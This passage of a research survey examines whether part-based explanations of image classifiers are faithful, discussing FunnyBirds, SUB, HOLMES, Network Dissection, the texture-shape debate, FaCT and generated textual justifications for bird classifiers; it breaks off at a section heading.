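An SD of 1 means the explanation always has the right order, and 0.5 means its order is unrelated to the true one. If the true order is tail, wings, beak, eyes, feet and an explanation swaps the tail and the wings, the rank correlation is 0.9 and SD is 0.95. SD depends only on the order, so System B, the invented classifier whose explanation gives the whiskers 1.2 although hiding them lowers the class score by 0.1, could still have an SD of 1. This would happen if hiding the claws lowered the score by less, and hiding the fur by less still.

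The contrastivity score measures target sensitivity. Suppose a bird shares its beak and feet with species A, and its wings and tail with species B. The explanation for A should give more credit to the beak and feet, and less to the wings and tail, than the explanation for B does.

### Which methods did well

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. The table shows some of them, with the mean of the three scores in the last column.

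| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Chefer LRP on ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| RISE on ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
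| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from patches of 33 × 33 pixels, had the highest mean. It is close to system A, which scores each part from that part's own pixels. Grad-CAM, Chefer LRP and Integrated Gradients are post-hoc methods that trace a score back through a trained network, and RISE hides random areas of the picture and records the effect. LIME, another post-hoc method, had means of only 0.29 to 0.30, but it marks pixels just as important or unimportant, so it produces no part scores and gets 0 on two of the three measures by default.

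Correctness was the weak point throughout. Even the best value, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. On ResNet-50, the five post-hoc methods that produce part scores scored 0.53 to 0.59 (rank correlations of 0.06 to 0.18). They often found the important parts but ordered them little better than chance. The network also made a large difference. Grad-CAM's mean was 0.17 higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, so a method that does well on one network may do badly on another.

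Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of the patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 51% touched the same kind of part as the prototype's training patch. About 26% touched no part at all, and 18.5% included four or five of the five parts.

### Later scores for prototype networks

ProtoPNet's correctness of 0.24 is strange because it means a rank correlation of −0.52, so its explanations would have tended to reverse the true order of the parts. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced most of the problem to an error in the published code. Fixing the error raised correctness to 0.75.

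Opłatek and colleagues also objected to the boxes. In one example, a box covered nearly the whole bird, and the eyes received a score of 333 although their score on the underlying similarity map was 0. When they used the similarity maps directly, correctness rose to 0.83, higher than in any of the 24 original combinations. Three of the four completeness measures fell, which they attribute to the boxes having included too many parts. Papers such as *ProtoQuant* (2026) still compare prototype networks on this benchmark, so the choice between boxes and maps can affect how new models rank.

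In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) tested three more prototype networks and their own ProtoFM, which learns prototypes on top of an unchanged pretrained transformer. They also measured consistency, which they defined as the share of prototypes that keep to the same part of the bird. All the means below use the three scores from *FunnyBirds*.

| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean | Consistency |
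|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, corrected, boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 | – |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Turbé and colleagues report a mean score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it beats all 24 original combinations. But their mean also includes accuracy and independence from the background, on which nearly every model scores close to 1. On the original three scores, ProtoFM comes just below BagNet.

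In this comparison, the explanations that were easiest to name were among the least faithful. Every PIP-Net prototype stayed on one part, so a user could name them all with confidence, yet the model scored 0 on contrastivity. ProtoViT's prototypes moved between parts, but its part scores were a much better guide to what the network depended on. The 0 may exaggerate PIP-Net's fault, though. Random part scores would be right about half the time, but the formula counts ties as failures. PIP-Net used only two prototypes per prediction on average, so it may often have produced ties by giving no credit to any part for the two other species.

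ProtoPNet's corrected correctness score of 0.83 means a correlation of 0.66, much higher than its rank correlation of 0.17 on CUB photographs in the isolation audit. The two tests used different networks and different regions, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that the FunnyBirds networks had been trained on birds with missing parts.

### When either of two parts is enough

Removing one part at a time gives the wrong impression when two parts can stand in for each other. Suppose a classifier decides between cat and dog with this rule, where w is 1 if the whiskers are visible and 0 if not, and e is the same for the ears:

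m = 3 × max(w, e) − 1

| Visible | Margin | Probability of cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers and ears | 2 | 0.88 | Cat |
| Ears only | 2 | 0.88 | Cat |
| Whiskers only | 2 | 0.88 | Cat |
| Neither | −1 | 0.27 | Dog |

Removing the whiskers alone or the ears alone changes nothing, so single deletion gives each part an importance of 0. Removing both lowers the margin by 3 and changes the label. The classifier uses only these two parts, but an experimenter who tried only single deletions would conclude that it uses neither.

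A zero can therefore mean that the function never depends on a feature, or only that the feature has no effect near a particular input. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes these cases. The whiskers have no effect here because the ears are visible, but they would determine the answer in a photograph where a hat covers the ears.

Other ways of sharing out the credit have drawbacks too, because no pair of scores can express that either part alone is enough. Shapley values, which Wolf and colleagues used for pixels, would give each part 1.5, because whichever is added first raises the margin by 3 and the other adds nothing. The total is right, but a classifier that adds 1.5 for each part separately would get the same scores, even though deleting either part would lower its margin. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) proposes scoring each feature by its largest effect in any combination,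 so that a duplicate cannot erase it. Whiskers and ears would then get 3 each, which adds up to twice the real effect.

Researchers have built tests with redundant features. In a clip-art task from *PIP-Net* (2023), two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, so deleting either from a picture with both leaves the right answer unchanged. *TempShap* (2026), which concerns time-series forecasts, uses two equally noisy copies of one signal alongside irrelevant signals. It compares two ways of dividing credit among the signals, and these give different results when the copies are highly correlated but agree when the correlation is only 0.20. Cat parts are presumably much closer to the highly correlated case, since whiskers, muzzle and ears nearly always appear together.

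FunnyBirds itself contains a lot of redundancy. It has only 50 species among 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so when one part is deleted, the remaining four should fit just one species in about 92% of cases. In those cases, a network that has learnt the task perfectly should give the same answer as before. Deleting a part may still lower the logit a little, but ranking the five parts by such small changes could be close to arbitrary. This may partly explain the low correctness scores.

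Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that treats each part individually, and that the real network need not work this way. They argue that an explanation has to simplify, and that most existing methods give one number per feature anyway. In the 2024 paper, they add that no single level of simplification is right. This is a fair reason to test part scores one part at a time, but it doesn't justify reading a zero as proof that a part went unused.

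The preservation and deletion checks help with this because they can remove several parts together. In the cat example, an explanation that lists only the whiskers passes the preservation check, since the whiskers alone keep the label at "cat". It fails the deletion check because the ears are still there and also keep the label at "cat". Only an explanation that lists both parts passes both checks.

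### Birds with one attribute replaced

A model can correctly predict "blue crown" from the rest of the bird, since nearly all blue jays have one. On ordinary photographs, this gives the same answer as using the crown itself, but the answers differ for a blue jay with a yellow crown.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 realistic pictures of such birds, 50 for each of 768 pairs of a species and a new attribute. The pairs draw on 33 CUB species and 32 attributes, most of them colours. They used FLUX, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a text prompt. FLUX tends to draw an ordinary blue jay even if the prompt specifies a yellow crown. They therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At first, they averaged the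 two predictions of what noise to remove wherever these were similar. They gradually reduced this averaging until the pictures developed independently, and then discarded the second one.

Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 1,485 candidate pairs. They used a visual question-answering model to reject pictures that lacked the new attribute, and kept the 50 most confidently recognised of the rest. They dropped more pairs after human checks. People who labelled the finished pictures chose the new attribute 94.0% of the time.

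The main test uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes and then use them to predict the species. It covers the 17 attributes that appear both in SUB and in the models' usual training labels. Except where marked in the table, the models learned from labels that are the same for every picture of a species.

| Model | Reports new attribute | Still reports old attribute | Accuracy on the SUB attributes in CUB photographs |
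|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint training | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent, labels for each picture | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Joint, labels weighted by annotators' confidence | 5.8% | 6.0% | 85.8% |
| Separate network for each attribute | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |

The two middle columns need to be read together, because a model that always answers "absent" never reports the old attribute. The separate networks almost always answered "absent", so their failure was not caused by inferring attributes from the species. The evidence for such inference is in the first two rows. Those models were about 96% accurate on photographs, but on the altered birds they reported the old attribute, the usual one for the species, more often than the new one in the picture. Their training encourages this, since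 a model that recognises the species can get every label right. With labels for each picture, models reported the old attribute less often but did not report the new one more often.

Bader and colleagues point out that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison is a little harsh, because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a good model learns to predict "absent" more often than not. The team also tested CLIP and similar models, which match pictures with phrases, by having them choose among all the options for a body part. These models picked the new attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing, but they still picked the old one in 18% to 27%.

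Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the predicted class. The results support the slightly weaker claim that the attribute predictions depend on the rest of the bird. A bottleneck could predict a blue crown from blue wings without identifying a blue jay. Either way, the explanation wrongly gives "blue crown" as a reason. Some of the errors may also come from the use of generated pictures, since the study compares them with real photographs rather than with unaltered generated birds.

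### From artificial birds to photographed cats

A method can do well on FunnyBirds and still misdescribe a classifier trained on cats. The cartoon birds have five clearly separate parts that combine almost at random, and the training images include birds with some parts missing. Training on these images encourages a network to represent the tail separately from the wings, but training on cat photographs does not encourage the same separation between whiskers and muzzle. FunnyBirds also has no part as thin as a whisker or as widespread as fur.

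Hesse and colleagues accept that their dataset "is not fully representative of natural images", but argue that the test remains useful because explanation methods still struggle to describe networks trained on these simple birds. They also recommend running it alongside tests on real photographs, and report that more realistic backgrounds and textures made little difference to the results. If a method cannot rank five separate parts of a cartoon bird, there is little reason to trust its ranking of a cat's whiskers, muzzle and ears. Success on the birds is much weaker evidence that a method can rank the cat's parts correctly, because the cat is harder.

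SUB gets closer to photographs, since it can test models trained on CUB without retraining them. However, the species of its birds are less certain. For 6 of the 33 species, human checkers recognised the intended species in no more than about half of the pictures they examined. Bader and colleagues reply that the new attribute matters more than a perfect likeness. That is reasonable when testing whether a model can detect the attribute, but less reasonable when testing whether it falls back on the species, which requires a recognisable species.

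The 2024 study by Hesse and colleagues applies the deletion test to real photographs, including photographs of cats, but deletes squares instead of object parts. It divides each photograph into 16 squares, or 64 in a further check, and deletes one at a time. The squares do not depend on what the photograph shows, so their outlines cannot reveal the class.

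## Whether ordinary classifiers use parts at all

Deleting squares from a photograph can show that the evidence for "cat" lies in the upper left, but it doesn't match that region to a named part. An ordinary classifier has no built-in part detectors, prototypes or attribute layer to do so, and it learns only from photographs and class labels, which don't include part names such as "whiskers". To explain its answers by parts, a researcher has to supply the names and then find out whether anything in the network corresponds to them.

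### From a list of parts to a score

Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *HOLMES*, took the names from a dictionary of parts. Their method explains a trained convolutional classifier in four steps:

1. Look up the parts of the predicted class in a knowledge base, a database of facts such as "a cat has a tail". If the class is missing, use the parts of a broader class, such as "bird" for "seagull".
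2. Collect pictures of each part, either by cropping photographs with labelled parts or by searching the web for phrases such as "sorrel head" (a sorrel is a reddish horse).
3. Keep the layers of the classifier that compute features, and train new final layers on top of them to tell the parts apart.
4. For each part, use Grad-CAM to find the pixels that the new layers respond to, paint over those pixels in grey, and measure how far the original classifier's score for the class falls.

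The last step gives each part a number:

score drop = (class score before − class score after) / class score before

If hiding the head lowers the score for "cat" from 0.90 to 0.27, the head's score drop is 70%. The explanation includes a part only if the part's score drop exceeds 10% and the new layers reliably recognise it in other pictures.

Dibitonto and colleagues explained VGG16, a network trained on ImageNet. They used labelled parts for 13 PASCAL-Part classes and web searches for 81 ImageNet classes, which left about 320 pictures per part after they removed duplicates and outliers. Hiding one part lowered the class score by an average of 49% for PASCAL-Part and 42% for ImageNet. Hiding the most important part in each picture lowered it by 82% for PASCAL-Part and 73% for ImageNet, where the drop ranged from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats.

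The effects are large and causal, since painting over the pixels changed the score. It is less certain that the named part was responsible. Dibitonto and colleagues checked the locations by scoring each part's heat map against the labelled boxes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The maps averaged 0.74, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary Grad-CAM map of the whole object used as if it showed the part. For cats the two figures were 0.74 and 0.68, so the map for a cat's tail or leg locates that part only a little better than a map of the entire cat does.

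The masks are also nearly the same size for every part, because the method keeps roughly the top 17% of each map. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is the area of a square 92 pixels wide, which will often hide much more than a tail. Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring parts, such as a horse's legs and hooves, can get almost the same mask, and that a mask for the legs may include some of the ground.

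A useful control would be to hide an equally large area elsewhere on the animal. The study does compare a combined map of all the parts with erasing patches in random order. The combined map does much better, but any map centred on the animal probably would too. The score drops also are not shares of the original score, because with about four parts per class and an average drop of 49%, they add up to nearly twice that score. The masks must overlap, or the classifier must need several regions at once.

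### What the dictionary settles in advance

HOLMES discards any part that lies entirely within another part. For a cat, it keeps the head, legs, feet and tail but removes the mouth and whiskers. So it could never identify whiskers as the part a classifier used, even if the classifier used nothing else. It would identify the head, which would be true but leave out the most informative detail.

The list of parts also determines whether an explanation can cite fur. The list for domestic cats in ImageNet is head, tail, legs, fur and feet, while the list for cats in PASCAL-Part is head, torso, leg and tail. The same VGG16 can therefore appear to rely on fur in one experiment and not in the other because only one list includes the word.

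Neither list includes a sofa, so if VGG16 recognised cats partly by the furniture, HOLMES could not show this, except by accident when a mask for the legs covered some of the sofa. The score drops do measure something about the classifier, but only for parts that people already associate with cats. Readers will tend to find the result plausible because the method excluded every implausible answer before processing the image.

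*PCEvE* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a fixed list of parts, but divides the credit among them more carefully. It explains classifiers that assess drawings of people, for example by guessing the gender of the person who drew them. A separate detector finds parts such as the hair, eyes and hands. The method then creates a version of the drawing for every combination of visible and hidden parts, which takes 2^K pictures for K parts, or 128 for seven. It calculates a Shapley value for each part from the classifier's outputs, as Wolf and colleagues did for pixels. In one example, hair contributed most to the answer "female".

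These credits add up to the difference between the score for the full drawing and the score with every listed part hidden. Anything the classifier takes from the rest of the drawing gets no credit. The score with all the parts hidden would show how much the list leaves out, and Lee and colleagues already compute it as the score for one of the 2^K pictures. Publishing it next to the credits would warn readers when the list had missed most of the evidence.

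### Part detectors inside the network

A researcher can also start from the network and ask what each of its units responds to. A unit here is one filter in a convolutional layer, which produces a map of its responses across the picture. In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared such maps with photographs in which people had labelled every pixel. Their method, *Network Dissection*, gives a unit the name of the concept whose labelled area best matches the area where the unit responds strongly:

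overlap = area in both / area in either

If a unit responds strongly over 100 pixels, the labelled wheels cover 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the overlap is the 50 shared pixels divided by the 200 covered in total, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its overlap exceeded 0.04, so a unit called "wheel" could respond to many things besides wheels.

This is evidence of correlation and location, but it doesn't test whether the unit affects the answer. Dibitonto and colleagues note its further finding that equally accurate networks can differ in how interpretable their units are. Evidently, a network can be accurate without having many units that match concepts people have names for.

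In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues added a causal test by switching units off and measuring how classification changed. Networks trained to recognise scenes had units that matched trees, although nobody had labelled trees in their training pictures. Switching off a unit leaves the photograph intact, which avoids the problem of grey patches, but it may still give the later layers inputs they never received in training. The effect of removing a unit is causal, but the unit's name still comes from the overlap, so the change in classification might be due to something other than trees that the unit also detects. The main experiments also concern objects in scenes, which are easier to separate than the parts of an animal.

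The most relevant study of parts is *Do Semantic Parts Emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, which Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari published in 2018. They compared filters with the part boxes in PASCAL-Part and found good matches for only a minority of the labelled parts. Because the labels might have missed some parts, they also asked people whether filters responded consistently to any part at all. Both experiments tested where in an image filters respond. The researchers then examined whether the filters most useful for recognising an object were the ones that responded to its parts. This is more direct evidence about the classifier's decision, but it does not show which parts, if any, a particular classification depended on.

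The clearest example of a network assembling an object from parts comes from *Zoom In*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in 2020. They examined the weights that connect a unit that responds to cars in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, to units in the previous layer. Window units increase the car unit's response when they are active in the upper part of its receptive field and decrease it when they are active in the lower part. Wheel units do the reverse. The car unit therefore responds most strongly to windows above wheels.

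Weights are better evidence than overlap because they are part of the computation. However, the unit's response is not the network's final score for a class of car, and the names "window" and "wheel" again depend on people judging what each unit responds to. Olah and colleagues also found that the network spreads its car feature over several units in the next layer, some of which mainly respond to dogs, so switching off one of those would affect how the network processes both cars and dogs. A single circuit shows that a network trained on class labels can combine parts this way, but not that it usually does or that it has a similar circuit for whiskers.

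In the third step of HOLMES, the new layers distinguished parts well, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.9 on PASCAL-Part. Dibitonto and colleagues conclude that the original network already contained knowledge about parts. The features must contain enough information to separate a head from a tail. But the new layers have the same structure as VGG16's final layers, which have more than 100 million adjustable weights, so they may have learned much of how to recognize a head themselves. Information in the features also doesn't have to affect the class score. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, cite earlier findings that networks can encode an object's shape in their middle layers even when shape does not determine the answer.

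### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, proposed a well-known alternative to the account in which a network combines edges into parts and parts into objects. In their view, textures matter more than an object's overall shape. Their best-known picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71.1% for the original photograph. For the altered one, it gave "Indian elephant" 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

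Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, and showed the results to people and to four networks. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG16, the network that HOLMES explains. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, its figure rose to 81%. The preference therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the architecture.

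*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that a classifier can do well without the arrangement of parts. Its BagNet, the classifier that did best on FunnyBirds, doesn't use the positions of its patches. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the right class was among its top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A patch that size is about 2% of the picture and could hold an eye or a nose, so BagNet may still use parts. But in most photographs, a patch of 9 × 9 pixels holds only a tuft of fur or the corner of an eye, and Geirhos and colleagues still report 70.0% for a version with patches that small, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

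BagNet shows that small patches are enough to classify a large share of ImageNet images, but it doesn't show that other networks classify images the same way. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network recognizes a cat by how its parts are arranged, such as ears above whiskers.

### Testing texture again

Several groups have since questioned the use of pictures with conflicting cues. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer carries over colour and bits of outline along with the texture, and covers the background as well as the object. A network that collects evidence from every position therefore receives far more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Participants in the original experiment also chose their answers from buttons showing silhouettes, which may have drawn their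 attention to shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio doesn't show how often a network recognised either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose among all their classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures, the texture in 21%, and something else in most. People had trouble too, and agreed with one another much less about the textures than about the shapes.

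Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time instead of putting different kinds in conflict. They used 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted the shape of parts, which they call local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table shows the share of original accuracy that each network and a group of 20 people retained.

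| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. This is the most encouraging result in the texture debate for part explanations, because it suggests that networks need features roughly the size of a part. The first column shows that ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83.2% of its accuracy when the tiles were out of order, so it usually did not need the parts to be in their proper places. However, the tiles are about 75 pixels wide, so in some photographs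 a single tile can hold a cat's whole face.

The 6 × 6 shuffle is harder to interpret because it also damages small patches of texture. Its tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel window, the size BagNet uses, fits entirely inside a tile in only about 2% of positions, and nearly every other window contains a cut. A network that only collected small patches of texture might therefore lose accuracy just as sharply. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial edges may affect a network independently of shape.

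The strengths of the changes also differ. By the study's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang and colleagues tried to correct for this. They described every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how well these separated the 16 categories:

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

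damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues then compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, so the researchers conclude that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues, but equalising the damage is probably not the whole reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which leaves no cut edges, and used a blur that weakens outlines more than the smoothing filter does. At one representative setting, before the damage was equalised, ResNet-50 retained 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. The choice of alteration may therefore matter as much as equalising the damage. Jiang and colleagues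 accept that their conclusions depend on the alterations, models, pictures and features they used.

Blurring removes small parts as well as texture. A blur that spreads each point over several pixels would nearly erase a cat's whiskers and the fine pattern of its fur. If blurring a photograph of a cat changes the network's answer, the test cannot show whether the network needed the whiskers or the fur pattern.

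The cues a network relies on also depend on the subject of the pictures. Burgert and colleagues found that ResNet-50 relied much more on texture when trained on satellite photographs than when trained on everyday ones. On most of their medical datasets, the networks depended heavily on colour. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may therefore not use the same cues as one trained on all of ImageNet.

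### What this means for "fur"

Geirhos and colleagues treated fur as a texture in their experiment. Their texture pictures of animals were typically close-ups of skin or fur that filled the frame, and all four networks classified them correctly. When the surface of a cat was changed to elephant skin, the classification changed too, although the cat's outline remained. So of the features in DARPA's cat sentence, fur may have the best experimental support, even though it fits the definition of a part least well.

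However, this evidence supports the use of a particular pattern. A network that separates a tabby from an elephant by the tabby's coat may respond to stripes of a certain width and contrast, which "it has fur" describes poorly. To explain the difference between the network's cat and dog scores, the reason would have to be something like "it has this kind of fur". The second reason on DARPA's slide, "It has this feature" with a small picture, might be more accurate here than a description in words.

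HOLMES treats fur as if it had a single location. Its explanation for one jaguar photograph listed fur and tail as the reasons, while the head had a score drop of zero because the method failed to find the head. A jaguar's spots are probably good evidence for its class, so "fur" is believable. But the mask covers only some of the fur, and the tail and head have fur too. Testing fur as a texture would require replacing the pattern over the whole animal without changing its outline or the background. Style transfer on the full picture comes close, but it also changes the background.

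### Tracing concepts to the class score

Starting from a dictionary misses unexpected cues, and starting from single units misses features spread over several units. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a network whose class score is an exact sum over features, called concepts, that it has learned without part labels. A concept may be a wheel, a colour, a texture or something with no everyday name.

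The first of the design's two components is a type of layer called B-cos. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. A B-cos layer has no constants, and it scales each result by how closely the input and weights point in the same direction. For any one picture, a stack of these layers gives the same result as a single multiplication, so the output splits exactly into contributions from the inputs.

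The second component is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the features at each position as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned collection. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and allowed at most 8, 16 or 32 to be active at one position. The rest of the network receives only the rewritten features. As a result:

logit for a class = Σ_k contribution of concept k

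In one example, a concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the logit for "school bus", and a wheel concept is used for several vehicle classes. Each concept's strength also splits exactly into pixel contributions, so its map does not depend on enlarging a coarse grid, as ProtoPNet's boxes do. The map would show if pixels far from the wheel contributed to the wheel concept.

Even when contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't predict how much the output will change when a concept disappears, because the multipliers depend on the picture. For example, suppose a B-cos unit multiplies the ordinary weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between its weights and inputs. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4), the cosine is 1 because the two point in the same direction, and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. If the second input is removed,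 the weighted sum is 1.8, the cosine falls to 0.6, and the output is 1.08. The output falls by 3.92, which is more than the second input's contribution of 3.2.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also deleted concepts one after another, starting with the one that contributed most. The logit fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other common measures of importance. At one middle layer, deleting a few concepts eliminated most of the model's accuracy, because those concepts contributed to every decision. Such concepts are necessary for the answer "cat" but may not explain why the model didn't answer "dog".

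Many of the concepts do not match the parts that people label. One responds to the masts of ships, which PartImageNet does not label. Another responds to the blaze on a dog's face, the pale stripe between the eyes, which is only a small part of the labelled "head". A dictionary of parts would have left out the masts and described the blaze too broadly. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used software to name their concepts, and it produced "jerseys" for one, which fits, but "flexible" for the one they describe as limbs.

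This is the strongest evidence here that a network trained on class labels can base its scores on recognisable parts, along with much else. But it comes from a network built for the purpose. Adding the concept step to B-cos networks lowered their ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points, but most people don't use B-cos networks. An ordinary ResNet-50 has no such sum, so researchers have to estimate the contributions.

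### Body parts as a check on pedestrian detectors

Parts can be useful for checking a network even when nobody knows whether it relies on them. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings* (2022), Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid described a way to do this for a pedestrian detector, which has no output for heads or arms. Without changing the detector, they trained small additional models to recognise such concepts from its internal features, much as HOLMES does for cats. They then wrote rules connecting the new outputs with the detector's own, for example that a visible body part should belong to a detected person.

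Because both outputs are degrees of confidence, the rule gets a degree of truth as well. A common formula for "if A, then B" is:

truth = min(1, 1 − A + B)

If the confidence in a head at some position is 0.9 and in a person there is 0.2, the rule's truth value is 0.3, which is low enough to trigger a warning. Schwalbe and colleagues report that monitoring for broken rules identified detection errors.

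The experiment shows that a detector's features contain information about body parts and roughly where they are, but not that the detector uses this information to find people. A warning of this kind even suggests that the detector didn't use it for that picture, since the features revealed a head and the detector still reported no person.

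## Explanations that name parts in words

A text generator can also turn a classifier's internal features into a whole sentence, like the one about the cat on DARPA's slide. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that does this for the CUB birds. For a photograph of a Kentucky warbler, the system names the species, then adds "because" and a description of a yellow bird with a black cheek patch and black crown.

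Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which describes how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits the output. For example, citing a filter with a high activation would be introspection, while citing a bird's red eyes is justification. They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision. They therefore never intended their generated sentences to report what the classifier computed, although a reader who sees "because" will probably assume that the sentences do.

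### A reward that ignores the picture

The system starts from an ordinary bird classifier with an accuracy of 84%. A text generator receives the classifier's features and the predicted species, and writes the sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word and draws one at random. It learned from five descriptions per picture, which people had written for another purpose. Training minimises:

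L = −Σ_t log p(w_t | earlier words, image, class) − λ × average of p(class | sentence)

In the first term, w_t is word t of a description that a person wrote, so the term is small when the generator gives that description a high probability. For the second term, the generator produces its own sentences, and a separate classifier estimates the probability of the correct species from each one. This probability is the reward. Training makes sentences with high rewards more likely, and λ sets the weight of the rewards.

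The sentence classifier never receives the picture. In an invented example, a photograph shows a cat with its claws retracted. The generator first produces "a furry animal with a long tail", which earns a reward of 0.3 because it also fits many dogs. It then produces "a furry animal with whiskers and sharp claws", which earns 0.8 even though no claws are visible.

The first term depends on the picture, but it does not measure whether the generator's own sentences match the picture. It can even lead to the same behavior, because if most descriptions of cats mention whiskers, the generator can lower this term by mentioning them whenever it receives the label "cat".

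Hendricks and colleagues tested how the label influenced the sentences by changing the label and keeping the picture. When they labelled a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, the sentences included colours that the birds did not have. The picture still had some influence, since the red and yellow in the oriole's sentence were close to its real yellow-orange. Training also made the sentences more typical of their species than human descriptions were. The sentence classifier recognised the species from 59% of the generated explanations but only 22% of the descriptions written by people.

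One version of the generator received only the species, so it produced the same sentence for every photograph of that species, like system C in the opening example. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system's average rank was 2.78, compared with 2.92 for the species-only version and 3.11 for a version that received only the photograph. The bird watchers therefore slightly preferred a fixed sentence about the species to one based on the photograph alone, though the gaps are small and there were only two judges.

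Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied a similar weakness in systems that answer questions about pictures. If the text generator receives the question and the predicted answer, it can produce a convincing reason from those alone. Ambsdorf removed these inputs step by step and measured whether the same parts of the system's input affected both the answer and the explanation. The match improved only for the words of the input, not for the picture, and only on one of two datasets.

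### Checking the phrases against the picture

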